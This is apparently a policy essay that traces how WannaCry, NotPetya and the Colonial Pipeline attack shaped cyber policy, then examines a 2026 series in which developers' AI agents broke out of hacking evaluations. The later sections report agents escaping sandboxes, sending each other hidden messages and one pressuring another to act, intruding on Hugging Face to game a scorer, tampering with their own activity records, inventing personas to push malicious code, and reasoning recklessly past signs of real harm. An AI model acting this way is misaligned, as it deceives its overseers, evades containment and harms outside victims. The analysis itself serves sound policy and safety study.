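In the first days after WannaCry, much of the criticism targeted the NSA. In *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*, published on 14 May, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that governments had repeatedly let hacking tools leak, and compared the theft of the NSA's tools to Tomahawk missiles being stolen from the American military. Fortune (2017) covered this criticism at length. Smith also accepted that Microsoft had "the first responsibility" to deal with attacks, and pointed out that many customers had not installed a patch released two months earlier. At that point there were failures by the NSA, Microsoft and its customers to discuss, and no foreign enemy had been identified.

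The discussion had changed by December, when a reporter asked Bossert how much the NSA was to blame and he said "not at all." He argued that North Korea had turned a flaw into a weapon and used it recklessly. He agreed that the government should protect its tools better, but added that Smith was now "standing with me on this". Two months later, the White House statement on NotPetya did not mention EternalBlue.

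Bossert had a point, because keeping a flaw secret is very different from attacking hospitals. But whether the NSA should have kept the flaw secret for so long was a separate question, and naming a hostile state made it easier to avoid. Attribution was probably not the only reason people lost interest in the NSA, since Downs would have expected attention to fall by December anyway. In Britain, the independent National Audit Office kept the health service's own failures in the news by publishing its findings in the same month that British officials blamed North Korea.

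The attacks count as galvanizing by the two-year test, since sanctions are binding and the NHS spent more on security. But the sanctions applied to the attackers, and no new American law required companies to install patches. The British security rules for essential services that took effect in May 2018 came from a European directive adopted before WannaCry.

### The rules for keeping flaws secret

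The attacks also affected how the American government handles flaws that software companies do not know about. Since 2010 it has used the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to report these flaws to the companies or keep them secret for spying, police work and military operations. An agency that finds a flaw recommends what to do, other agencies have five days to object, and a board votes if they cannot agree. Every year, the board reconsiders the flaws that the government has kept secret.

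The government published a revised charter for the process in November 2017. It favours disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. In the White House's *Improving and Making the Vulnerability Equities Process Transparent is the Right Thing*, Rob Joyce, the official responsible, acknowledged that recent global incidents had increased interest in the process. But he thought disclosing everything would be "tantamount to unilateral disarmament", because other countries would keep collecting flaws.

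Officials say the process leads to disclosure about 90 percent of the time, but that percentage means little unless we know how many flaws agencies keep secret and how dangerous those flaws are. The process also exempts flaws that agencies buy under confidentiality agreements or get from some foreign partners. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* notes that the process is a policy rather than a law, so a president can change it. A bill introduced five days after WannaCry began would have written the process into law, but it failed.

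Joyce promised annual reports with figures, and Congress later required them, but the public did not see one until January 2025. That report, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, is a single page. It states that the government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, ten of which it had considered in earlier years, but it does not state how many the government kept secret. The intelligence agencies also do not record how many of the 39 the software companies fixed.

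### Microsoft's Digital Geneva Convention

Smith had made a more ambitious proposal three months before WannaCry. Microsoft's *The need for a Digital Geneva Convention* (2017) called for a treaty to protect civilians from state cyberattacks in peacetime. Governments would promise not to attack private companies or critical infrastructure, and would report flaws to software makers instead of stockpiling them.

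After WannaCry, Smith had a finished proposal and a frightened public, a good opportunity under Kingdon's theory. But he lacked support from powerful governments, which would have had to give up weapons they were using. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) thought even the United Nations' stalled talks on state behaviour online might be easier to revive than his proposal would be to adopt.

No government turned the proposal into a treaty. In April 2018 Microsoft and other technology companies signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, promising not to help governments attack innocent people, but the World Economic Forum's *These large tech companies vow not to aid government cyber attacks* (2018) reports that it was unclear whether any of them would have to change what they did. That November more than 50 states backed the Paris Call, a French list of voluntary principles. MIT Technology Review's *France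 has launched a global cyber arms pact* noted that the United States, Russia and China had not signed. The United States joined three years later. Six years after making their promise, the Accord companies were still asking UN members to accept new limits on cyberattacks.

### Who paid Merck's losses

Insurers changed their rules more than most governments did. Merck's property insurance covered damage to its computers, but its insurers refused to pay for the damage from NotPetya. The policies excluded "hostile or warlike action" by a government, and the insurers argued that NotPetya was such an action if Russia was responsible.

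A New Jersey judge ruled for Merck in December 2021 because the exclusion applied to armed conflict, and the insurers had not rewritten it even though they knew that states carried out cyberattacks. An appeals court agreed in May 2023, and Merck settled with the remaining insurers in January 2024. The courts did not need to decide whether Russia was responsible, because the exclusion did not apply either way. In 2022, Mondelez and Zurich settled a similar dispute over a claim of about $100 million.

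Lloyd's of London, an insurance market, then told its insurers to rewrite the exclusion. From 31 March 2023, their specialist cyber policies had to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously damaged a country's ability to function. The policies also had to explain how the insurer and customer would decide whether a state was behind an attack. If a government publicly blamed a state for an attack, the victims could therefore lose their insurance payment.

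### If no state is responsible

The agents in a rogue AI outbreak might have no human operator and might not be acting on anyone's behalf. But if they came from a company's own servers, the company could compare its records with the attack and might identify them in days rather than months. OpenAI, for example, was able to say that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. If the agents ran on altered open weights, investigators might recognise the model but never find out who had started it.

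A developer whose agents escaped by accident would be in much the same position as the NSA, which also lost control of something dangerous it had made and did not intend the resulting harm. But a private company would have less protection than the NSA, which could rely on secrecy and whose government had a foreign enemy to accuse. Victims could sue the company for negligence without proving that it meant harm, and its government could fine it or order it to stop testing. This makes useful regulation more likely than it was in 2017, though the company could still blame victims who had not secured their computers, often with good reason.

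Sanctions and indictments could make other developers more careful, but they would not stop the agents. Insurers might have to pay for the first outbreak, because an exclusion for state-backed attacks would not apply if no state was behind it. They would then have a strong reason to exclude rogue AI or to demand better security from customers, though they took almost six years after NotPetya to change the Lloyd's policies.

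Governments might also suspect a state attack when no state was involved. Russia disguised NotPetya as ordinary ransomware, and a government could similarly disguise an attack as an escaped AI agent. Officials would have to rule this out before accepting a developer's explanation, and a developer facing large lawsuits would have an incentive to encourage their suspicion.

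## Ransomware and the Colonial Pipeline shutdown of 2021

On 7 May 2021, staff at Colonial Pipeline found a ransom note on a company computer and shut down a pipeline that carried about 45 percent of the fuel used on the US East Coast. Within a week, drivers had emptied thousands of petrol stations, several governors had declared emergencies, and President Joe Biden had signed an order on cybersecurity. Criminals had already been using ransomware for years to lock the files of American hospitals, schools and towns, and national politicians had done little about it.

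### Paying up before 2021

In 2016 a Los Angeles hospital, Hollywood Presbyterian, paid hackers about $17,000 to get its systems back. Baltimore refused to pay a ransom of about $76,000 in 2019 and estimated that the attack cost it $18 million. Comparisons like this made paying look sensible, especially for victims with insurance. When Lake City, Florida, paid about $460,000 that year, its insurer covered all but $10,000. The insurer probably saved money, since rebuilding a city's network can cost more than a ransom, but the payment also gave criminals a reason to attack other cities.

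Each attack hurt one place for a few weeks, and everyone else paid a little through taxes and insurance premiums. As with spam, people who had not been hit had little reason to ask about the total cost. In July 2019, American mayors passed a nonbinding resolution against paying ransoms.

Specialists were better prepared than politicians. On 29 April 2021 a task force organised by the Institute for Security and Technology published 48 recommendations, including an international coalition against ransomware and a duty to report ransom payments, but its members could not agree on whether to ban payments. Investigators later found that hackers had entered Colonial's network on the day the recommendations came out.

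### The shutdown

The hackers got in with a leaked password for an old remote-access account that did not require a second proof of identity. They were working with DarkSide, a group that supplied ransomware to other criminals for a share of the proceeds. They locked some of Colonial's office computers, but investigators found no sign that they had reached the equipment that moves fuel. The shutdown that people remember was Colonial's own precaution. It stopped the pipeline in about an hour because it did not know how far the hackers had got.

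The Department of Homeland Security (2021) said the shutdown temporarily disrupted critical fuel supplies throughout the East Coast. Drivers made the shortage worse by filling up while they could. More than 10,000 petrol stations ran out, and the average American price passed $3 a gallon for the first time since 2014. A federal safety agency told people not to put petrol in plastic bags. Colonial restarted the pipeline on 12 May, but many stations stayed empty for days.

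Colonial paid 75 bitcoin, then worth about $4.4 million, the day after it found the ransom note. The unlocking tool it received was so slow that staff relied largely on their own backups. On 7 June the Justice Department announced that it had recovered 63.7 of the bitcoin, after the FBI obtained the key to one of the hackers' accounts. That was 85 percent of the ransom in bitcoin but only about half its original value in dollars, because bitcoin's price had fallen.

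### Why petrol got a response

NotPetya did perhaps $10 billion of damage, mostly inside companies. The Colonial shutdown affected tens of millions of people at once, and television could show the queues for fuel. Perhaps no computer attack fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event better. The FBI also named DarkSide within three days, whereas the White House took seven months to name a culprit for WannaCry. Ransomware stayed in the news because at the end of May another gang closed American meat plants owned by JBS, which paid $11 million.

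A later attack suggests that the political response depends heavily on how visible the disruption is. In February 2024 a gang called ALPHV, which the FBI had linked to people from DarkSide, attacked Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical payments across the United States. Pharmacies had trouble filling prescriptions for weeks. The company's owner paid a $22 million ransom, and the hackers obtained data on about 190 million people. By almost any measure this was worse than a six-day pipeline shutdown, yet bills to set minimum security standards for health companies stalled. Patients encountered the problem individually at pharmacy counters, and delayed insurance claims gave television news little to show.

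Cost could also explain the difference. The government's first pipeline order applied to about 100 companies, while security rules for health care would affect thousands of hospitals, many of them short of money. Two cases are too few to tell the explanations apart.

### Pipeline rules and an order drafted earlier

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), better known for airport checks, also oversees pipeline security. Before the Colonial shutdown it relied on voluntary guidelines, although it had the legal power to issue emergency orders. Within three weeks of the shutdown it issued its first, which told pipeline companies to report attacks and appoint a security coordinator. A second followed in July. Dragos' *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025) summarises the version of the second order that took effect in May 2025, which requires companies to identify their critical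 systems, control access to them, watch for intruders and divide their networks into separate parts. If its network is well divided, a company might not have to stop its pipeline when an office computer is infected.

These orders were binding and TSA has kept renewing them, so Colonial passes the two-year test as a galvanizing event. GAO counts five such directives, which now also cover railways. But they are temporary, and CyberScoop's *TSA extends cyber requirements for pipeline owners* describes one of the renewals. TSA (2024) proposed a permanent rule in November 2024, which was still only a proposal in June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026).

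Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on 12 May 2021, soon after the shutdown began, but officials had been working on it for months and journalists had described a draft in March. They were reacting mainly to SolarWinds, a spying operation discovered in December 2020, in which Russian hackers got into federal agencies through a software update. The order covered federal agencies and the companies that sell them software, and placed no requirements on pipelines. The Colonial shutdown probably had much more effect on when Biden signed the order and how many people heard about it than on what it contained.

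Parts of the order have since lapsed. It created a board to investigate major cyberattacks, much as other bodies investigate plane crashes, but the Trump administration dismissed the board's members in January 2025. A year later, the administration stopped requiring agencies to collect a form in which suppliers vouched that their software was secure.

### The reporting law that still has no rule

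In 2021 no general federal law required companies like Colonial to tell the government about an attack. Congress tried and failed to add such a duty to a defence bill that year, then passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) links the law to SolarWinds, Colonial and fears of cyberattacks after Russia invaded Ukraine, so the Colonial attack alone was apparently not enough to get it passed.

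CIRCIA will require companies that run essential services to report a serious attack within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. But these requirements take effect only when the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main federal agency for protecting civilian networks, issues a detailed rule. Congress gave CISA two years to propose the rule and another 18 months to finish it (*CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*, 2026). CISA published its proposal in April 2024. Many companies objected that the proposal covered too many businesses and duplicated other rules, and CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule.

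CISA then held more meetings with industry in June 2026, after a gap in its parent department's funding had delayed them. Its next target for finalizing the rule was September (Nextgov, *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September*, 2026), which it also missed. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported on 10 November that the rule had been at the White House since 1 October and was still pending. Five and a half years after the shutdown, most American companies could still choose whether to tell CISA about an attack, though TSA's orders required pipeline operators to do so.

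CIRCIA suggests that a law, like the agencies Downs described, can outlast the alarm that led to it and still do very little, because the detailed rule takes years to write and by then the companies that must obey it are the ones following it most closely.

### An international club and bans on paying

Biden raised ransomware with President Vladimir Putin in June 2021. In January 2022 Russia arrested several suspected hackers, including one who an American official said was responsible for the Colonial attack. The cooperation ended after Russia invaded Ukraine the next month.

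The Counter Ransomware Initiative has lasted longer. The United States brought together just over 30 founding members in October 2021, according to Teo (2025), in *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the 5th International Counter Ransomware Initiative*. Members share information about attacks and the accounts criminals use, and they help one another respond. The American Treasury also began imposing sanctions on cryptocurrency services that handled ransoms. By October 2026 the initiative had 76 members, but its summit that month ended without a joint statement for the first time, as Pundyk, Kim and Pérez-Alonso (2026) note in *Is the Counter Ransomware Initiative Keeping Up With Ransomware?*

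The International Counter Ransomware Initiative made its clearest commitment in 2023, when all 50 members at the time agreed that institutions under their national governments should not pay ransoms, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The promise did not cover private companies, which pay many of the ransoms. American officials had already decided against a general ban, though North Carolina and Florida have banned their state and local governments from paying. Ransomware exists because people pay, so a ban that everyone obeyed would destroy the business. But a hospital that cannot restore its records may have to pay to treat patients safely, and some victims would pay secretly despite a ban.

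Britain plans to go further by banning ransom payments by public bodies and by companies that run critical infrastructure. It confirmed the plans on 3 December 2026, but Parliament still has to pass the ban as part of a National Security Bill. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) refers to recent attacks that stopped production lines and emptied shop shelves, though ministers had proposed the ban before the worst of them.

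*UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (Martin, 2026) reports that the government dropped a plan to make victims outside the payment ban tell officials before paying, which would have let officials stop some payments. Under the new plan, medium and large organisations must report attacks within 72 hours but need to disclose a payment only after making it. The government also won't publish a full list of the infrastructure companies the ban covers. This weakens the deterrent, because criminals who attack any vulnerable target may not know that a victim is forbidden to pay.

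### What the yearly figures can show

Most estimates of ransom payments come from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency. IBM's *Ransomware payouts hit all-time high, but that’s not the whole story* gives its totals for 2021 to 2023, and The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* gives them for the later years. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives the share of victims who paid. The attack counts come from Freed's *More Ransomware Attacks but Less Ransom Payments in 2024* (2025) and Poddar's *Ransomware attacks soar as hackers pivot to small businesses* (2026).

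| Year | Ransom payments | Share of victims who paid | Attacks counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $983 million | no figure | no figure |
| 2022 | $567 million | 78.9% | no figure |
| 2023 | $1.1 billion, later revised to $1.25 billion | 72.2% | 4,400 |
| 2024 | $892 million | 63.8% | 4,634 |
| 2025 | $820 million, likely to rise to $900 million | 28.8% | nearly 8,000 |

The totals grow as researchers trace more payments, so the latest year always looks better than it was. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* compares the first count for 2025 with the revised one for 2024. The first count for 2024 was $813 million, about the same as the first count for 2025. A rival company, TRM Labs, also found payments fairly steady, at about $850 million, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Ransomware Activity Continues to Expand But Payments to Bad Actors Stagnated*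 (2026).

The attack counts are less reliable. The figure for 2025 comes from websites where gangs name their victims, and Chainalysis describes it as a 50 percent rise, which implies about 5,300 in 2024 rather than Freed's 4,634. Gangs sometimes repeat old victims or copy names from one another. They also list mainly victims who refuse to pay, so a record number of names could partly reflect the good news that more victims are refusing. If gangs attacked 100 organisations and listed every one that refused, a drop in the number paying from 64 to 29 would raise the number of names from 36 to 71 without any more attacks.

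Neither series is a good test of government policy. Payments fell by 42 percent in 2022, the first full year after Colonial, but nearly doubled in 2023 even though governments had not relaxed their rules. Freed reports that payments fell from $492 million in the first half of 2024 to $321 million in the second, after police seized servers belonging to LockBit, then the largest gang, and ALPHV disappeared with the Change Healthcare ransom. Policing probably contributed to that drop. The long fall in the share of victims who pay is more encouraging, but better backups could explain much of it.

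Ransoms are also a small part of the damage. The casino company MGM refused to pay a ransom in 2023 and lost more than $100 million, according to ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023*. The Record puts the damage from a 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover at over $2.5 billion, about three times the total ransoms Chainalysis had traced worldwide that year.

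### A brief interruption

The Colonial shutdown ended the old tolerance of weak security at pipelines, but only interrupted the tolerance of ransomware in general. Two years later, ransom payments were heading for a record. Police and governments are still working on the problem, and Virtual Routes' *The long road to holding ransomware criminals accountable* (2026) added 20 developments from July to September 2026 to its list of countermeasures. But expectations have fallen. *Major critical infrastructure disruptions are inevitable, acting CISA chief says* (Geller, 2026) describes how American policy has moved from preventing attacks towards recovering from them.

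The criminals also learned from the Colonial attack. DarkSide announced that it had wanted to make money, not cause problems for society, and within a week it said it was closing. Some criminal forums banned advertisements for ransomware because it was attracting too much attention. Rogue AI agents could also shift toward less noticeable crimes, even if none of them planned to. Defenders would hunt hardest for agents that caused shortages, so those left after a few years would mostly be ones that stole small amounts from victims who drew little attention.

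Extortion by rogue agents might not stand out either. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) shows that AI is already common in this crime. If rogue agents locked a hospital's computers, the attack would look like ordinary ransomware until somebody proved that no criminal was collecting the money.

A rogue AI outbreak comparable to the Colonial shutdown would have to interrupt something millions of people use every day, though the agents would not have to intend the interruption. Suppose a food wholesaler finds rogue agents running on its servers. They have used $40,000 of computing power and touched nothing else, but the company cannot be sure of that, so it shuts down its ordering system for five days. By the third day, supermarkets in several cities have no fresh food, and shoppers are clearing the shelves of everything else.

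Politicians who had ignored agents on television boxes would have to respond to that. They would probably start with food wholesalers, as TSA started with pipelines, and require them to separate their ordering systems from their other computers. The agents on the television boxes would keep running. Rules for AI developers could come as quickly only if some agency already had the power to impose them, as TSA had over pipelines in May 2021.

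## The AI agent break-ins of 2026 and the dispute over what they meant

On 16 July 2026 the AI hosting company Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know whose agent it was. On 21 July OpenAI admitted that its own models had broken in during a test of their hacking ability. Over the next two months Anthropic, Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered outside organisations' computers. Unlike the Colonial Pipeline hack, which criminals carried out for money, these break-ins had victims that no human had chosen. People disagreed about whether to blame the models, the companies or the speed of AI progress.

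### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI had given its agents a set of hacking problems so hard that some may have no solution. It meant the agents to work separately and offline, but they found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. The main attack on Hugging Face ran from 8 to 13 July. OpenAI later asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the events of that week. They found that 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages and that 700 of those agents had joined the attack, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

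In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said the models had been looking for the test's solutions. But METR and Redwood found that the agents already knew how to produce an answer to any of the problems, and broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could make their answers look honestly earned. They also tampered with records of what they had done. The scorer OpenAI used never checked how an agent had reached its answer, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

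The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, copied some private data and collected passwords and keys. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with the company's public models and datasets. The company rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. The agents also used four accounts on other companies' services, and by 19 July they had full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

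### The disclosures that followed

Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a running list of accidental cyberattacks by AI companies, records most of the later cases:

| Made public in 2026 | Whose models | When they acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | Anthropic | From April | Broke into three organisations' systems |
| 4 August | Mostly Anthropic, in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute | 25–28 July | Tried to get malicious code into a public software project |
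| 5 August | Meta | No date given | Broke into one company's systems |
| Early September | OpenAI | From May | Used an old German-language wiki to exchange messages |
| September | Anthropic | January | Broke into outside systems in a fourth incident |
| 11 September | OpenAI | May | Flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with malicious packages |
| 18 September | Google | May | Entered three companies' systems |
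| October | OpenAI | From May | Edited test pages on Wikimedia sites and sent them heavy traffic |
| 9 October | Anthropic | No date given | Submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department |

The order in which the incidents became public depended on which developers searched for them and which chose to disclose them. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic found three incidents but missed a fourth, which it discovered in August. Google knew about its cases in July but confirmed them only after the Wall Street Journal asked. It argued that they did not warrant disclosure because its model had done no harm and had stopped each time it recognised a real company. One testing contractor, Irregular, was involved in incidents at all four developers.

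The harm was real but limited. In the most serious of Anthropic's first three cases, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data, and Anthropic later added that the model had deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package that 15 outside systems installed within about an hour. The two victims Anthropic initially reached had noticed nothing. The British institute's agents failed in their attempts, and the institute knew of no harm.

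Even a single incident can look harmless or harmful depending on how it is described. The AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses AI-generated summaries and has two entries on the Meta case. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) records no damage. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) counts the model's changes to the other company's systems as harm to property.

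### Why this was not an outbreak

None of these incidents was a self-sustaining outbreak. The models ran on computers that developers or testers paid for, so people could shut them down by stopping the tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that none of the models in its first three cases had copied itself elsewhere.

Some of the behaviour would still help a rogue AI in an outbreak. Mythos 5 tried to use payment credentials and find cryptocurrency, though only to buy a phone number, and it failed. OpenAI's agents also changed one another's behaviour. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Matthew Green, a cryptographer quoted by Willison, points out that if agents passed such messages through email or WhatsApp instead of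 a shared file store, they would have the ingredients of a worm.

### Five days without a culprit

Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events, which it analysed within hours using an open-weight model. The company could tell from the log what the intruder had done, but not which model it was or who was running it. It wrongly suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated or an open-weight model with none. The company reported the attack to the police and described the intruder as the "agentic attacker" that security specialists had been predicting.

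The press initially described the break-in as a crime committed with AI. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* discussed which kind of model "the attackers" had used, and Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) was still reporting on an unidentified attacker on 20 July. If a criminal was responsible, the response was to catch them and improve defences, and there was no reason to ask how AI companies test their models.

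OpenAI did not at first suspect its own agents either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. An alert about unusual activity on 19 July led to an investigation, which connected OpenAI's agents to the break-in the next day. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this was.

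To attribute an incident like this, investigators have to establish which model acted, who was running it and whether anyone intended the result. Hugging Face could not establish any of this from its own log, but OpenAI could, because it had the agents' instructions, their actions and the reasoning they wrote down as they worked. OpenAI needed only a day or so to search these records, compared with the seven months it took to attribute WannaCry, but no outsider could have done the search.

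OpenAI therefore also controlled most of the evidence about what the incident meant. By 24 July other people in the industry were demanding that it release more (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). METR and Redwood Research received about 1,300 agent transcripts, and METR took no payment. But the two groups focused on a single week, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. Redwood Research notes that they did not check OpenAI's own account. OpenAI's report also omitted the exact instructions the company had given the agents.

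### A loss of control

Many people called the Hugging Face break-in a warning shot. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, asked what people should expect from much more powerful models if nobody could contain this one. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) also quotes an anonymous OpenAI employee who said that models had escaped test environments before and that it was impossible to patch every escape route. In March, before the break-in, Fortune (2026) had published a warning that a rogue agent could do anything a person could do on a computer.

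If developers lost control because AI is improving faster than their ability to contain it, every leading developer has the same problem, and the remedies are stronger containment, closer monitoring and slower development. OpenAI accepted much of this. On 26 August it called the incident a warning shot "for us and for the world", and its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.

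The account also suits OpenAI in some ways, since a warning to the world presents one company's failure as a shared problem. Its president, Greg Brockman, had already called the attack "indicative of the times we are in" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). But pausing training is expensive, and OpenAI is unlikely to have done it just for appearances.

### Careless companies

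Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former auditor of safety systems in nuclear plants, blamed poor security. She told TIME that the kind of isolated software environment OpenAI used is "notoriously insecure", and that this one was never fully sealed. Nuclear plants, by contrast, often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet. In Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), Glyn Moody called "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that hides other problems, though his article also covers researchers' calls for a slowdown. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos argued in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* that ordinary security practices still decided the outcome.

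On this account, the companies that ran the tests are to blame and should be made to follow security standards that other dangerous industries already have. However, Gold reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* that Meta's spokesperson attributed the break-in to "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) rejected misconfiguration as an excuse and asked for federal testing standards.

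Good evidence supports this account. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the tests had been offline as intended. OpenAI found that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

But poor security explains only how the models reached outside systems. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) distinguishes the configuration errors at Meta and Anthropic from the OpenAI case, in which the agents found their own way out. The British tests had no barrier because the institute had deliberately allowed internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out. An agent in those tests invented several people to persuade a volunteer programmer to accept malicious code. A barrier would have protected the volunteer, but it would not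 have changed what the model was willing to do.

### Hype or a pretext

Some people distrusted the alarm. In *The “Rogue AI” Scare*, Kyrylenko (2026) asked in the right-wing magazine The New American whether rogue AI was a threat, hype or a "new globalist push". If it was hype or a push for power, the culprits are companies seeking attention and officials seeking a reason to regulate, and the remedy is to reject new rules. Chirag Mehta, an analyst quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, joked that Anthropic's message was "We are much better than OpenAI. We got 3."

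The break-ins were real incidents, not publicity stunts. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew where the attack came from, outsiders uncovered the RubyGems attack, and Google kept quiet for as long as it could. But a company can still benefit from a real incident. OpenAI's admission described "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and encouraged security teams to apply for access to its models. Constellation Research also fairly points out that neither OpenAI's models nor Anthropic's would have hacked anyone without being told to hack something.

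### A reckless model

In July Anthropic said its incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It had told Claude that the exercise was a simulation with no internet access, and Claude had apparently believed it. In September Anthropic withdrew that judgement and admitted that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

Anthropic's researchers restarted Mythos 5 from different points in the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same computer outputs without the earlier history were much more likely to recognise that a system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased, because it had interpreted evidence in ways that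 justified continuing. It also found that the model had been reckless, meaning willing to risk harm to finish a task.

In one result from July, an unreleased research model stopped by itself once it recognised a real target. When the researchers reran the situation, the model usually kept attacking, which made the July result look much less reassuring.

On this account, the fault lies in how the developer trained the model, so the remedy is better training and more realistic tests before release. Training may already be helping. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for two newer models. Anthropic does not know how well these figures predict behaviour outside a simulation.

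Anthropic found that its models had not hidden their actions, worked with other agents or pursued any goal beyond the assigned task. OpenAI's agents had done at least the first two. But Anthropic's finding covers only its own four incidents. It had not yet assessed a case from the British tests, in which Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless after somebody publicly challenged its code.

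The evidence best supports the view that the break-ins resulted from both weak security and reckless model behaviour. A government that accepted only the security explanation would write rules for test environments and leave training alone, even though the same models could later have full internet access while working for customers. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use and that the safeguards on its released models would add protection.

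### If no developer came forward

The RubyGems attack of May 2026 looked like spam at the time, which shows how people may interpret an agent's attack when nobody claims the agent. Cybersecurity Help's *RubyGems temporarily suspends new account sign-ups due to malicious attack* (2026) quoted a board member of Ruby Central, the organisation behind the library, who called it a "coordinated spam-publishing campaign". Staff closed registration for several days and removed more than 500 packages. The culprit was unknown, and the remedies were better filters and limits on new accounts, as is usual for spam.

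Four months later the non-profit Nightingale Collective attributed the attack to OpenAI's agents. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names or author details, and the agents had opened 49 of the same files as the agents on the German wiki. Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*, reports that OpenAI then confirmed its involvement but described the agents' tasks as "benign". The agents had mostly been collecting public information from British local government websites, but they had also tried to steal users' access keys.

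According to the Nightingale Collective, OpenAI had never told RubyGems that it was responsible. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, concluded that OpenAI either could not find the attack in its own records or had found it and kept quiet. He thought the most convincing evidence was the attacking agents' resemblance to the wiki agents, which OpenAI had already confirmed were its own. The investigators therefore relied on that earlier admission as well as on traces the agents left that more or less identified them.

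Agents running on altered open weights might leave no such clues, and no company would have records of what they did. As with ransomware, people would probably assume that criminals were behind the thefts until somebody proved otherwise, and sceptics could say that AI researchers were exaggerating again.

If the agents ran their model on hijacked machines, investigators would have an advantage that Hugging Face lacked, because a captured machine could contain the weights, the agents' notes and perhaps their instructions. Researchers could run the model themselves and repeat the kind of experiment Anthropic did. They might then show that the agents were choosing their own victims, even if they never found out who had started them.

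## What the American government did after the AI break-ins

By early December 2026, almost five months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Congress had passed no law in response. Six companies had signed a voluntary accord with President Trump, a new White House task force had demanded incident reports without naming a penalty for refusing, and members of Congress had written three far-reaching bills. The break-ins are the best test so far of how the American government would use a policy window opened by rogue AI, though an imperfect one. People could end these incidents by stopping the agents, while a real outbreak would continue despite attempts to stop it.

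### Why state law did not require disclosure

By October 2026, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on the most powerful AI models, with rules on safety plans and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from AEI, a conservative think tank. California's law, SB 53, was already in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but it defines a reportable incident mainly by deaths, injuries and catastrophe.

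SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a death or injury that resulted from losing control of a model, or from somebody tampering with or stealing a model's weights. The developer must also report harm from a "catastrophic risk", defined as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Hugging Face lost some private data and had to rebuild servers, which is far below these thresholds.

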